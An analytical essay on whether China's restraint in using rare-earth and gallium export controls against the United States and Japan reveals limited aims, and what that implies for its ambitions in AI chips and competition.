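### Signals and prior beliefs

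This reasoning assumes that observers judge the evidence sensibly, but experiments suggest they often do not. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Each player knew whether the chance that a partner had limited aims was a third, a half or two-thirds. Players chose whether to cooperate, saw what their partner had done, guessed whether the partner had limited aims, and then chose again. When the chance was a third and the stakes were intermediate, pairs of players with limited aims still ended up in conflict 60–80% of the time, although reassurance should be possible at those stakes under the model.

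People also seem to believe signs of hostility more readily than signs of conciliation. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment with a representative sample of Americans, respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as a believable sign of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Some of this asymmetry may be reasonable, because if hostile states usually bide their time, restraint is weaker evidence of a state's aims than escalation is. But it would also make a genuine attempt at reassurance easy to dismiss.

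*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) applies the idea of motivated reasoning to costly signals. Motivated reasoning is a deeper problem than distrust. Two people who start with different beliefs but agree on how an expansive state behaves should at least revise their beliefs in the same direction after the same event. People who reason from the conclusion they prefer may judge the event itself differently, so a sceptic can dismiss every Chinese concession as a trick while an optimist excuses every new control as self-defence.

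Other evidence suggests that observers do learn from costly signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that both members of Israel's parliament and the Israeli public responded to sunk costs and tied hands when judging a state's resolve. Yoder and Haynes's players also learned more from cooperation when the stakes were higher. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of cooperative first moves came from players with limited aims, so such a move revealed little. At the highest stakes, nearly 85% did, and players raised their trust by more after seeing one. This held at all three levels of initial trust, even though distrust made successful cooperation less common.

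Whether China's restraint persuades American officials is a separate question from whether it is good evidence of its aims. A sceptic and an optimist who start with very different views can still say in advance how often they would expect a China with expansive aims to hold back, and why. If the sceptic can give strong reasons for such a government to wait, the optimist should also give China's restraint less weight.

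## Rival explanations of China's restraint

Even a Chinese government with very large aims could have had good reasons to hold back. Analysts give four: mineral controls reduce China's sales and drive away customers, its officials were still learning to use the controls, its chip industry needs time to catch up, and the United States can retaliate. A fifth explanation is that China's aims are limited. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

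| Explanation | Timing | Scope | Truces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited aims | China acts only after a foreign measure | Similar to that of the foreign measure | China lifts its controls once the other side lifts its own |
| Cost of using the controls | Rare and brief use | Goods that earn China little but that buyers badly need | China relents before buyers find other suppliers |
| Inexperience | Harsher controls as laws and staffing improve | Clumsy at first, more precise later | China uses the pause to build up its agencies |
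| Saving leverage | Restraint for as long as China needs foreign chips | Rules that protect its hold on supply | China prolongs talks and delivers slowly |
| Mutual deterrence | Restraint whenever the target can hit back | Harsher treatment of weaker targets | Each side keeps the truce because it fears the other's suspended measures |

All five explanations predict that China would accept a truce with the United States and renew it, so the Busan truce does not show which is right. They differ more on how China would treat a weaker country, whether better tools would make it harsher, and whether it would stop once it got what it asked for.

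### Limited aims and the Chinese account

Chinese officials present the controls as lawful and not aimed at any particular country. In October 2025, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that they followed common international practice and helped protect world peace, according to Xin (2025), in *G7 reportedly mulls joint rare-earth response against China*. UIBE's *全球观察* (2025), a press digest from a Beijing university, also reports the government's position that China did not want a trade war but was not afraid of one.

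If the controls are a non-proliferation rule, they should stay in place whatever the United States does, but if they are self-defence, they should end when the threat does. China has used each claim when it suited. After the Geneva truce it kept the April 2025 licensing rule, and *Rare earth curbs rightly remain in place* (2025), published in the state-owned China Daily, defended this. After Busan it suspended the October controls in exchange for US concessions, although the notices had cited national security.

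Some outsiders also think China's goal was fairly narrow. Oliver Melton of the consultancy Rhodium Group, a former US Treasury representative in Beijing, called the October package a strategic decision meant to prevent future export controls on China (马 and 国, 2025). Wang Wenkai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, interviewed for the same China Youth Daily article, described the controls as an equal response to certain countries' abuse of export controls. But he added that China was seeking a greater say in how the world economy is run, which is a much larger aim than stopping new US rules.

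Limited aims fit the exchange at Busan and the timing of most rounds, since China usually acted soon after a US measure. They fit the scope of the controls less well. In *China's New Economic Weapons*, Medeiros and Polk (2025) concluded from a database of Chinese economic measures since 2018 that China was starting to use export controls to make foreign supply chains more dependent on its technology, as well as to retaliate. In January 2025, for example, China moved to restrict technology for a common type of lithium battery, and they thought it may have done so as much to keep its lead as to answer the United States. A country that only wants security might also protect its lead in batteries. But nothing the United States could offer at a summit would remove the motive to protect that lead, so such controls are likely to outlast any deal.

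### What the controls cost China

Xing and Hu (2026), in *China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage*, argue that China holds back because overusing its rare earth leverage would weaken it and speed up the decoupling of the US and Chinese economies. The Diplomat's *Symbolic No More* (2025) adds that China still needs foreign capital, technology and markets, so an exchange of sanctions could hurt China more than the United States.

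If cost were the main concern, China would choose controls that do a lot of damage for little lost income. The April 2025 rule was one such control. Xing and Hu report that China's total rare-earth exports in May were only 5.7% lower than a year earlier, while Chinese customs data show that its magnet exports fell 74%. China kept selling the more common rare earths and withheld small quantities of the ones that carmakers could not replace.

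Losing customers is more serious than losing sales, and Japan is the best example. In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near islands that both countries claim (Senkaku in Japanese, Diaoyu in Chinese). Shipments of rare earths to Japan then stopped. *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* questions the usual account of a deliberate embargo, but there was certainly some disruption. ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* cites a Japanese government survey in which all 31 companies in the rare-earth trade reported obstacles to exports. A manager at a manufacturer in China said customs officials had told the company to stop exporting until 29 September.

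Japan released the captain within days of the first reports of an embargo, but the stoppage lasted nearly two months, according to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*. Supply did not resume as soon as Japan met China's most urgent demand. China may have wanted to punish Japan further, or customs officers working from unpublished instructions may have been slow to return to normal.

Japanese buyers then reduced their dependence. In 2010 Japan bought 82% of its rare earths directly from China, and the share had fallen by 2012, according to Seaman (2012). Some glassmakers replaced cerium oxide in their polishing powders with materials such as zirconium. China also restricted rare-earth exports to other countries in 2010. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) found in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* that this set off a surge of innovation worldwide. They warn that restricting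 a critical input can end up helping the foreign industries that use it.

In 2012 China and Japan had another crisis over the same islands, but Ifri noted that China did not stop rare-earth shipments this time. Japan's ability to retaliate had probably not grown much in two years, but it had become less dependent on China. A stoppage would therefore have achieved less and driven away more customers. This favours the cost explanation over mutual deterrence in this case.

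Xue Gong, in RSIS's *China’s Use of Economic Punishment*, gives the strongest reasons to doubt that China still holds back to avoid losses. Gong argues that Beijing accepts some loss of market share to deter challenges on issues such as Taiwan. In Gong's account, Beijing expects rich countries to look for other suppliers anyway, and believes Western opinion of China is already so poor that it has little goodwill left to lose. Liu, in *China’s Long Economic War*, likewise reads the measures of 2025 as a message that China was prepared to "absorb pain".

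These arguments suggest that the risk of losing customers restrained China more in 2023 than it does now. The first serious control on a mineral leads many buyers to look for alternatives, so later controls drive away fewer of them. A government worried only about losing customers would therefore have less reason to hold back with each new control.

### Inexperience, and why the controls became harsher

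Medeiros and Polk attribute much of China's early caution to inexperience. When the US government put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, China had no legal way to do the same to an American company. Two weeks later MOFCOM announced an "unreliable entity list", but it took more than a year to publish the rules and did not name a company until February 2023. Officials had incomplete laws and little idea how using them would affect the economy.

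The dates of the mineral controls fit this account well. China's new dual-use regulation took effect on 1 December 2024, and Announcement 46 followed two days later. That month MOFCOM began enforcing new controls immediately, whereas it had previously waited about a month. It may have given gallium buyers notice in 2023 because its untested licensing office needed the time, rather than as a courtesy.

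*レアアースの地経学* (土居, 2025) describes China as learning over a longer period. After the 2010 stoppage, China lost a World Trade Organization case in 2014 over its export quotas and duties on rare earths. It then built a licensing system that names no country and restricts supply through delays and demands for information. Such restrictions are harder for outsiders to see and presumably harder for foreign governments to challenge.

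But China stopped shipments to Japan in 2010 without any of these laws, so inexperience explains the form of its controls better than its willingness to use them. Inexperience also cannot explain why China was restrained in November 2026. MOFCOM had more tools than ever, yet it extended the suspension of its gallium ban a week after the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips.

The truce may help MOFCOM gain experience. Neil Thomas suggests in *Asia ASAP* (Cutler, Daniels and Thomas) that Beijing could use the pause to build the administrative capacity for more precise and effective controls. This overlaps with the idea that China is saving its leverage, since under either explanation China would accept a truce and prepare for the next dispute.

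Between July 2023 and October 2025, China went from requiring export licenses for two metals to claiming authority over goods made in other countries. Better legal tools, stronger US provocation and larger aims could each explain this change. US measures became more severe as China's laws improved, so the overall trend cannot distinguish these explanations, but a few comparisons help.

- **Tariffs then and now.** In 2018–2019 China answered US tariffs mainly with tariffs. In February and March 2025 it answered two 10% increases with mineral licensing, company blacklists and a revived investigation of Google. The 2025 tariffs covered more goods, but China's methods had changed far more than the provocation had, which points to better tools.
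- **Chip rules before and after Busan.** The affiliates rule provoked the October 2025 package within ten days. The remote-access rule mattered more for AI, but by early December 2026 China had only threatened countermeasures. Its tools had not become worse, so something else must have restrained it.
- **Controls with no obvious trigger.** The ban on exporting magnet technology in December 2023 and the battery measures of January 2025 are the best evidence for larger aims, because neither closely matched a US action.

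US provocation best explains when China used its harshest measures. CSIS's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* also finds that China strengthened its controls when it faced blunt measures such as across-the-board tariffs. China could respond so forcefully because it had better tools. The fact that its measures became more severe is therefore only weak evidence that its aims grew, and the technology controls are a better place to look for such a change.

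### Buying time for chips

In 2020 Xi Jinping called for China to remove foreign inputs from its supply chains while making other countries' production depend more on China. He described this dependence as a countermeasure and deterrent against foreigners who might cut off China's supplies. A government following this plan would avoid a decisive confrontation until it could make enough advanced chips itself.

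Several analysts see the truce this way. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the Taiwanese academic Kuo Yu-jen, who thought Xi's goal at the year's summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of Eurasia Group said China had gained "strategic space", partly because the United States had eased its limits on technology.

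China's slow delivery on its promises fits this explanation. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China would now carry out its side of a promise "step by step" rather than all at once. According to Reuters, this gives Beijing leverage if Washington takes a tougher line. But Shen presented the approach as a lesson from past dealings, and a government with limited aims might draw the same lesson if it did not trust the United States. CISTEC (2025), a Japanese research centre on trade controls, had noticed a similar pattern after the London talks, when China eased some shipments but kept its licensing rules as a counter to US controls on AI chips and software.

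The idea that China is saving its leverage fits 2025 less well. If that were its plan, it should have waited while it still relied on foreign chips and chipmaking tools, but that is when it threatened its broadest mineral controls. It may have felt that the affiliates rule called for a strong response. It may also have worried that the controls would lose their force before its chip industry caught up.

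How long China can wait depends on supply from other countries, which is growing from a low level. According to the IEA, their share of magnet rare-earth refining rose from 9% in 2024 to 15% in 2025. The new US-funded gallium plants are not expected to reach full capacity before mid-2027.

Governments are now paying for much of the new supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon moved to become the largest shareholder in the American rare-earth producer MP Materials. That October the United States signed critical minerals agreements with Australia and Japan. *特朗普打造「稀土北約」產業鏈抗衡中國 美國能「彎道超車」嗎?* (呂, 2025) cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who said a fully diversified supply chain could take years to build but thought the United States could reduce its risk sooner by expanding existing plants in countries such as Australia.

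Japan's experience suggests that heavy rare earths will be the hardest materials to replace. Japan had been trying to reduce its dependence on China for more than 15 years when China tightened controls on exports to Japan in January 2026. In the first half of that year, Japan imported only 13 tonnes of dysprosium materials, 82% less than before the restrictions, and 204 tonnes of yttrium, a fall of 74%. Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who concluded that China would be hard to replace in the short term. Global Times is state-owned and has an interest in this conclusion, but the figures come from Japan's finance ministry.

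In October 2026 yttrium cost about $9 a kilogram in China and $1,150–1,175 elsewhere, according to Наумова (2026) of the newspaper Kommersant, citing the Financial Times. This gap of more than a hundredfold gives companies outside China a strong reason to build new plants, but it also shows how little they can yet produce. China could therefore lose much of its hold over gallium in a few years but keep control of heavy rare earths for longer. Waiting is a sound strategy for China only if its chip industry catches up in that time.

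### Mutual deterrence and the treatment of Japan

Asia Times describes the contest over rare earths and chips as one of "mutual vulnerability", in which each country can damage industries that the other cannot easily protect. In the Asia Society's commentary on Busan, Wendy Cutler expected China to hold its suspended October controls over the United States like a "hammer", which would make US tariff threats less credible. Melton's reading of those controls also fits this explanation. A government would want to deter new restrictions whether its aims were limited or very large.

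If fear of retaliation is what restrains China, it should treat weaker countries more harshly. Japan became a test of this in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's armed forces might respond to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. On 6 January 2026 MOFCOM banned exports of dual-use items to Japan for military users or for any use that could strengthen its armed forces. *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities* (Jiang and Xiong, 2026) reports that in February the ministry barred sales of such items to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 more on a watchlist. *China adds Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Thomson Reuters, 2026) reports that the ministry listed another 40 in the summer.

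MOFCOM (2026) called the February measures "completely justified, reasonable, and lawful". It said they were meant to stop Japan's "remilitarization" and acquisition of nuclear weapons. It also said they applied to only a few organisations and did not affect normal trade, but Chinese customs data contradict the claim about trade.

| Chinese exports, change from a year earlier | To Japan | To the world, including Japan |
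|---|---|---|
| Seven rare earths controlled since April 2025, January–June 2026 | −51% | −16% |
| Yttrium oxide, January–September 2026 | −98% | −26% |

The half-year figures come from a Nikkei report carried in Sputnik's *中國對日稀土出口上半年驟降51%，鏑鋱出口量歸零* (2026), and the yttrium figures from a Kyodo report in Sputnik's *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* (2026). Shipments of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes to 18, while shipments elsewhere rose from about 375 tonnes to 916, so Japan accounted for the whole decline in China's exports. The rise elsewhere is partly a recovery from the shortages of 2025, and sales to the United States were double those of a year before but still below their earlier level. Even so, China evidently had yttrium to sell and chose not to sell it to Japan.

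China was selective with magnets in the same way, but more mildly. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026) found that in the six months after Busan, China shipped the world more magnets than in any of the previous four years, but divided them unevenly among its main trading partners.

Taiwan is an issue in China's relations with both the United States and Japan. The United States sells weapons to Taiwan, which is more material support than a Japanese prime minister's remark. China has usually responded to these sales by blacklisting American defence companies, most of which, as Medeiros and Polk note, do no business in China. Against Japan, it cut off materials that civilian manufacturers need. This difference is the best evidence that China's restraint depends partly on the target's ability to retaliate.

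The Japanese case is not conclusive. Japan makes chipmaking tools and materials that China wants, so it could retaliate to some extent. And Gong thinks China punished Japan mainly to warn other American allies that might support Taiwan. Nor does China cut off countries just because they are weak; they have to anger Beijing first. South Korea and Germany received more yttrium oxide in 2026 than the year before.

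China also showed some restraint towards Japan. In May it resumed gallium exports to Japan after a four-month pause, sending 6,000 kilograms (Nurmamat, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*, 2026). No other country, including the United States, received any Chinese gallium that month. In July, magnet shipments to Japan were 52% lower than a year earlier, but in August they were only 17% lower, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). However, exports of unwrought tungsten were still down 95%.

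Nikkei's sources said China kept issuing some licences because it did not want Japanese companies to leave its supply chains altogether, and because it hoped they would tell their government that China still valued the relationship. Concern about losing customers can therefore restrain China even when the target has little power to retaliate.

Japan has since looked to the United States for help. The US government asked China to increase its exports to Japan as well as to American buyers, because Japanese and American supply chains are closely linked. If China agrees, Japan will have benefited from American leverage that it lacks.

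Mutual deterrence explains China's conduct towards the United States well, and cost explains why China did not cut off even Japan completely. Both would restrain a government with large aims about as much as one with modest aims. The Japanese case therefore makes China's restraint towards the United States weaker evidence of limited aims than it would seem from their dispute alone.

### How Americans read China's conduct

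Senior US officials have mostly not taken China's restraint as a sign of modest aims. Treasury Secretary Bessent described the October 2025 controls as "China versus the world", implying they were an attack on every industrial economy. When China suspended those controls, President Trump credited his tariff threats, according to 呂's report for the BBC. If he believes this, he will see Chinese concessions as proof that pressure works and may apply more of it.

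American analysts are more divided. Liu thinks that China chose "calibrated retaliation" to leave room for negotiation, but also that it was willing to damage its own economy to pressure the United States. Medeiros and Polk agree that China has generally limited the harm it did, but they worry more that its policy is moving from retaliation towards control of supply chains. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who advised President Obama on China, said in The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) that China wanted to prolong "this fragile stability" as long as it could. Each of these explanations could be true even if China's aims are not limited.

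Cutler's account of Busan helps explain why the deal reassured so few people. She wrote that China "drove a hard bargain" and insisted on getting something in return for every concession, so the deal showed little more than China's willingness to bargain. In the same commentary, Rorry Daniels welcomed the two presidents' confirmation that neither country wanted to destroy the other, but thought the meeting had produced little more than a "vibe check".

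The US government renewed its own suspensions and asked China for more rare earths, which suggests that it expects China to keep a bargain. At the same time, it continued to tighten its chip rules. In the week of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, a House committee called for limits on investment in China's aerospace industry, and a senator introduced a bill to end China's normal trade status. After a year of truce, American officials appear to believe that China will stop escalating if they do, but few seem to believe that its aims are modest.

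## Whether mineral restraint says anything about aims in AI

China's restraint has mostly concerned metals, magnets and tariffs. Using it to draw conclusions about AI requires assuming that a government restrained in one field is also restrained in another.

### How closely the two fields are linked

There are some reasons to think that China's restraint over minerals is evidence of its aims in AI. Xi Jinping has the final say over both trade and technology, and a leader who thought China could prosper without beating the United States would probably act on that view in both. The two governments have also bargained over both at once. American officials included AI chips in a 2025 deal about magnets, so China's conduct over magnets may partly reflect how much it wanted the chips.

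But China has much less at stake in gallium and germanium, which earn it very little, than a government would have in AI if it expected AI to decide which country is stronger in 2040. Rivals can also trade calmly while they race, as the Soviet Union did in the 1970s when it bought large amounts of American grain while building up its nuclear missiles. Calm trade might even help China in a race, because it still needs foreign chips and chipmaking tools. Restraint over minerals would then be a sign of larger aims in AI.

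A short calculation shows how much depends on the link. Suppose an observer thinks China's aims in AI are limited with probability 0.6 if its aims in trade are limited, and 0.4 if they are not. If China's conduct over minerals bears on AI only through its aims in trade, then

change in belief about AI = (0.6 − 0.4) × change in belief about trade

In the earlier example, restraint raised the belief in limited aims from 0.5 to 0.56 if an expansive state would usually show restraint too, and to 0.82 if it rarely would. The table applies those results to AI, again starting from 0.5. The strong link uses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

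| Belief in limited trade aims after restraint | Belief in limited AI aims, weak link | Belief in limited AI aims, strong link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Mineral restraint is strong evidence of China's aims in AI only if it is a good test of China's aims in trade and the two sets of aims are closely correlated. If calm trade helps China race in AI, the correlation is negative, and restraint should make an observer less confident that China's aims in AI are limited. The numbers are illustrative, but the history of two Nvidia chips gives some idea of how the link works in practice.

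### The H20: a security control in a magnet deal

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a processor Nvidia had scaled down for the Chinese market. The reason given at the time, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), was that H20s were helping China develop AI capabilities harmful to US national security. Nvidia estimated that it missed $2.5 billion of H20 sales in one quarter, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia and AMD to resume AI Chip sales to China* (2025), and The Sun reported that the company expected the curbs to cut its revenue by $15 billion.

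On 14 July Nvidia said it was applying to resume sales and that the government had promised it licences. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the next day, according to Malay Mail (2025). In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had denied to Congress that the London deal was a "quid pro quo", and had cited the H20 control as evidence that the administration was tightening its chip rules. By July he was calling the same control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported.

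Officials also gave reasons unrelated to minerals. Bessent said Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip. If so, the control was achieving little. Lutnick wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also wrote that Chinese pressure had probably played a role, but it exaggerated that pressure by saying China had stopped rare-earth exports entirely.

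Lutnick's statement makes the H20 the clearest case of mineral leverage changing US policy on AI chips. The House Democrats asked why the government was removing a security control after only three months, and a trade bargain explains the reversal better than a new view of the risk. But the control and the rare-earth licensing that China eased in return both dated only from that spring, so China mostly recovered what it had recently lost.

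China then showed little enthusiasm for Nvidia's H20 chip. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20. If China had used its magnets as leverage mainly to get AI chips, it would more likely have encouraged its companies to buy as many as they could.

### The H200: licensed by Washington, held up by Beijing

The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200, the more powerful chip that President Trump cleared for sale to approved Chinese customers in December 2025. The United States then approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports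 to China*).

It is unclear how much minerals influenced the decision, which followed both the Busan summit and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

The Chinese government kept most of the chips out of mainland China. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, had to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (2026). In mid-July a US trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped. ByteDance and Tencent received their first large deliveries in August, and regulators steered buyers towards keeping most of their chips in Hong Kong.

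The table compares what the United States allowed with what China accepted. The first figure comes from a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware, and the others from a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). All the figures rely on unnamed sources.

| H200 chips | Number |
|---|---|
| US-licensed allowance for each approved company | up to 100,000 |
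| Total that China might approve, as reported in July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| Received by each of several large internet companies by early November | about 10,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 |

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. The United States had tightened its rules on remote access to chips the day before, but the unsold stock in Hong Kong would have been enough reason to stop. The licensing policy was still in place in early December, but Nvidia had announced no plans to use it.

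Chinese companies clearly wanted more computing power. A person familiar with the market told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

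Officials had told companies that they could buy some H200s for training AI models but should favour Chinese processors for inference, or running a finished model. This guidance gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a large protected market while letting developers use better chips for training, where they matter most.

China's refusal of the chips is better evidence of its aims in AI than any mineral licence. If its leaders thought the next year or two would decide the competition, they would have had good reason to take all 600,000. They accepted slower progress in exchange for less dependence on the United States. This is evidence against an all-out sprint, but China might want independence only to avoid being cut off again, or it might want to overtake the United States later with its own chips.

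Refusing to import advanced chips also hurt China less than it appears, because Chinese companies could rent them in Southeast Asian data centres until the November rule. If China lets in the chips stocked in Hong Kong once renting becomes harder, its earlier willingness to wait probably depended on having another source.

### Whether minerals held back US chip policy

China may also have used minerals to discourage new American restrictions. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* (2026), a Reuters story from February, reported that the Trump administration had shelved several measures ahead of a planned summit. They included a ban on China Telecom's US operations, restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centres, and bans on TP-Link routers and on Chinese electric trucks and buses. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, said that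 China's willingness to use its rare-earth leverage "ties the president's hands".

The shelved measures concerned Chinese companies and products in the United States, and none restricted exports of AI chips. Some of the delay predated Busan, since Kessler had been slow to advance the measures through much of 2025. After the truce, however, superiors told staff who dealt with foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia", which looks like a change of policy towards China.

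The evidence on chips comes from a dispute over Megaspeed, a company US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia processors to China. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, August and on 5 November, but that Lutnick's Commerce Department did not carry it out. At the 5 November meeting, Lutnick warned that the controls "will start a trade war with China". Bessent said that the Treasury, Defense and State departments had all favoured restricting Megaspeed but that only Commerce could act (Rogelberg 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*).

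Trump's explanation supports the idea that fear of China's response caused the delay. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that Trump suggested Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Neither man is quoted as mentioning minerals, China's most damaging weapon in the last trade war.

The delay could have other explanations. Nvidia had largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling older chips would keep China from developing its own, so Lutnick had a reason to resist new curbs whatever China threatened. The Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Justice later took the lead in a criminal case. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

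The remote-access rule of 16 November 2026 shows that any US restraint had limits. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it on the day Trump left for a summit in China, when a government afraid of upsetting the truce should have been most cautious. The suspension of China's gallium ban had only 11 days left. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes such rules itself, so the wording suggests that other departments had overruled Commerce.

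By then, a scandal had changed the politics. Huang resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and members of Congress used the affair to promote three bills restricting technology exports, according to The Business Times. The House had already passed a bill on remote access. Congress does not have to negotiate with Xi, and many of its members want tougher controls, so China's mineral leverage probably affects Congress less than it affects the president.

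Most plausibly, mineral leverage helped reverse the H20 control and contributed to delays in 2026, but could not stop a major new chip rule once enough American officials wanted one. China can sometimes slow American policy but cannot set it, so its failure to win more does not show that it was satisfied with what it got.

### More direct evidence of China's aims

China's AI plans set large but limited goals. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) called for China to keep pace with leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and reach a world-leading level by 2030. It also called for China to be the world's "zhuyao" centre of AI innovation by 2030. "Zhuyao" can mean either "main", which implies first place, or "major", which leaves room for an equal. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrated on everyday use,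 with a target of over 90% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2030.

China's spending on chips suggests a serious effort but does not show what the effort is for. In 2024 China set up a third state fund for its chip industry, with capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A government would need such a fund whether it wanted a secure supply of chips or control of the world market.

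China is still behind in AI chips. Its own chips have yet to match Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne. By the end of October 2026, sellers in China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, roughly three times the price of one with H200s.

A shortage of chips is evidence about China's capabilities rather than its aims. Officials seem to think domestic chips are good enough for inference, since they asked companies to favour them for that work.

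While China is behind, its government would build more chips and data centres whether it wanted to catch up, reach parity or dominate. Catching up means closing most of the gap and securing a domestic supply. Parity means matching the United States and continuing to do so. Dominance means leading by enough to deny others advanced AI or set the terms on which they get it. These aims should lead to different choices, mostly once the gap is small.

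| Observation | Catching up | Parity | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending as the gap closes | Slows once supply is secure | Follows American spending | Keeps rising after China takes the lead |
| Sales of AI abroad | Secondary to needs at home | Competes alongside American products | Ties customers to Chinese systems and withholds the best from rivals |
| Limits on advanced AI | Resists any that would keep China behind | Accepts equal limits that both sides can check | Rejects limits when ahead, or wants them only for others |
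| Use of mineral leverage | To get chips and chipmaking tools | To stop new US restrictions | To hold back American data centres and chip factories |

The mineral record so far fits the parity column best, since China accepted a deal at Busan without relief from the main US chip rules and has objected mostly to new ones. But the October 2025 controls included a clause on advanced chips and AI research, which China suspended before using. That clause could have served the aim in the last column.

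China's conduct abroad is also ambiguous. Many Chinese companies favour open AI models, which anyone can download. A company that releases a model this way gives up much of its power to withhold the model, but may still make Chinese technology the standard. Bessent said in August 2025 that the United States did not want Huawei to build "a digital Belt and Road", meaning Chinese digital infrastructure across emerging markets.

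Talks about AI are more direct evidence for the third row. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to call their relationship one of "constructive strategic stability". A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) saw the phrase as part of a declining interest in decoupling. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the presidents' meetings in May and September also produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. In November Bessent was due to take part in an AI dialogue between the two governments in Shenzhen.

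After meeting Xi there, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Since its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China's government has called for AI to remain under human control, so it could accept general guardrails without changing its position.

These talks may well reduce the risk of accidents, but they reveal little about aims. A country seeking dominance has as much reason as any other to avoid an accidental war or losing control of its own systems. None of the announced terms requires either government to give up a chip, a data centre or a training run. China would reveal more about its aims by accepting checks on its largest data centres, particularly if it did so after its own chips had improved enough for the limits to hold it back.

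### The same test for the United States

American conduct since mid-2025 also looks restrained. The government suspended the affiliates rule, lifted the H20 control, licensed the H200 and shelved several other measures. It kept stronger tools in reserve and could reverse every one of these steps. If China's restraint on minerals is evidence that its aims in AI are limited, then this restraint is evidence that American aims are limited too.

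US officials have described much larger aims. The Biden administration wanted "as large a lead as possible" over China in advanced technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025). The Trump administration allowed more chip sales, but Lutnick presented them as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The H200 was also no longer Nvidia's best chip, and the newer Blackwell generation remained under export controls. Selling China older chips so that it does not build its own can be a way to stay ahead.

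Suspending the affiliates rule is even weaker evidence about US aims in AI. The rule had added little to the limits on AI chips, and suspending it helped to secure rare earths that American industry needed, so a government seeking the largest possible lead could have made the same trade.

American aims may really have shrunk. Bloomberg Law described the H20 decision as upending the earlier approach, and Trump seems to value trade deals more than some of his officials do. The dispute over Megaspeed suggests that the administration had no single aim, because Commerce and the Treasury wanted different things for months. China's government may be divided too. MOFCOM manages mineral exports while the planning agency decides on chip imports, and outsiders hear much less about their disagreements.

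The American case is a useful check because the United States has stated its aims publicly. Ten months after the H200 licences of January 2026, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting the chips they could not buy. A Chinese analyst who judged the United States only by those licences might have concluded that it had stopped trying to hold back Chinese AI.
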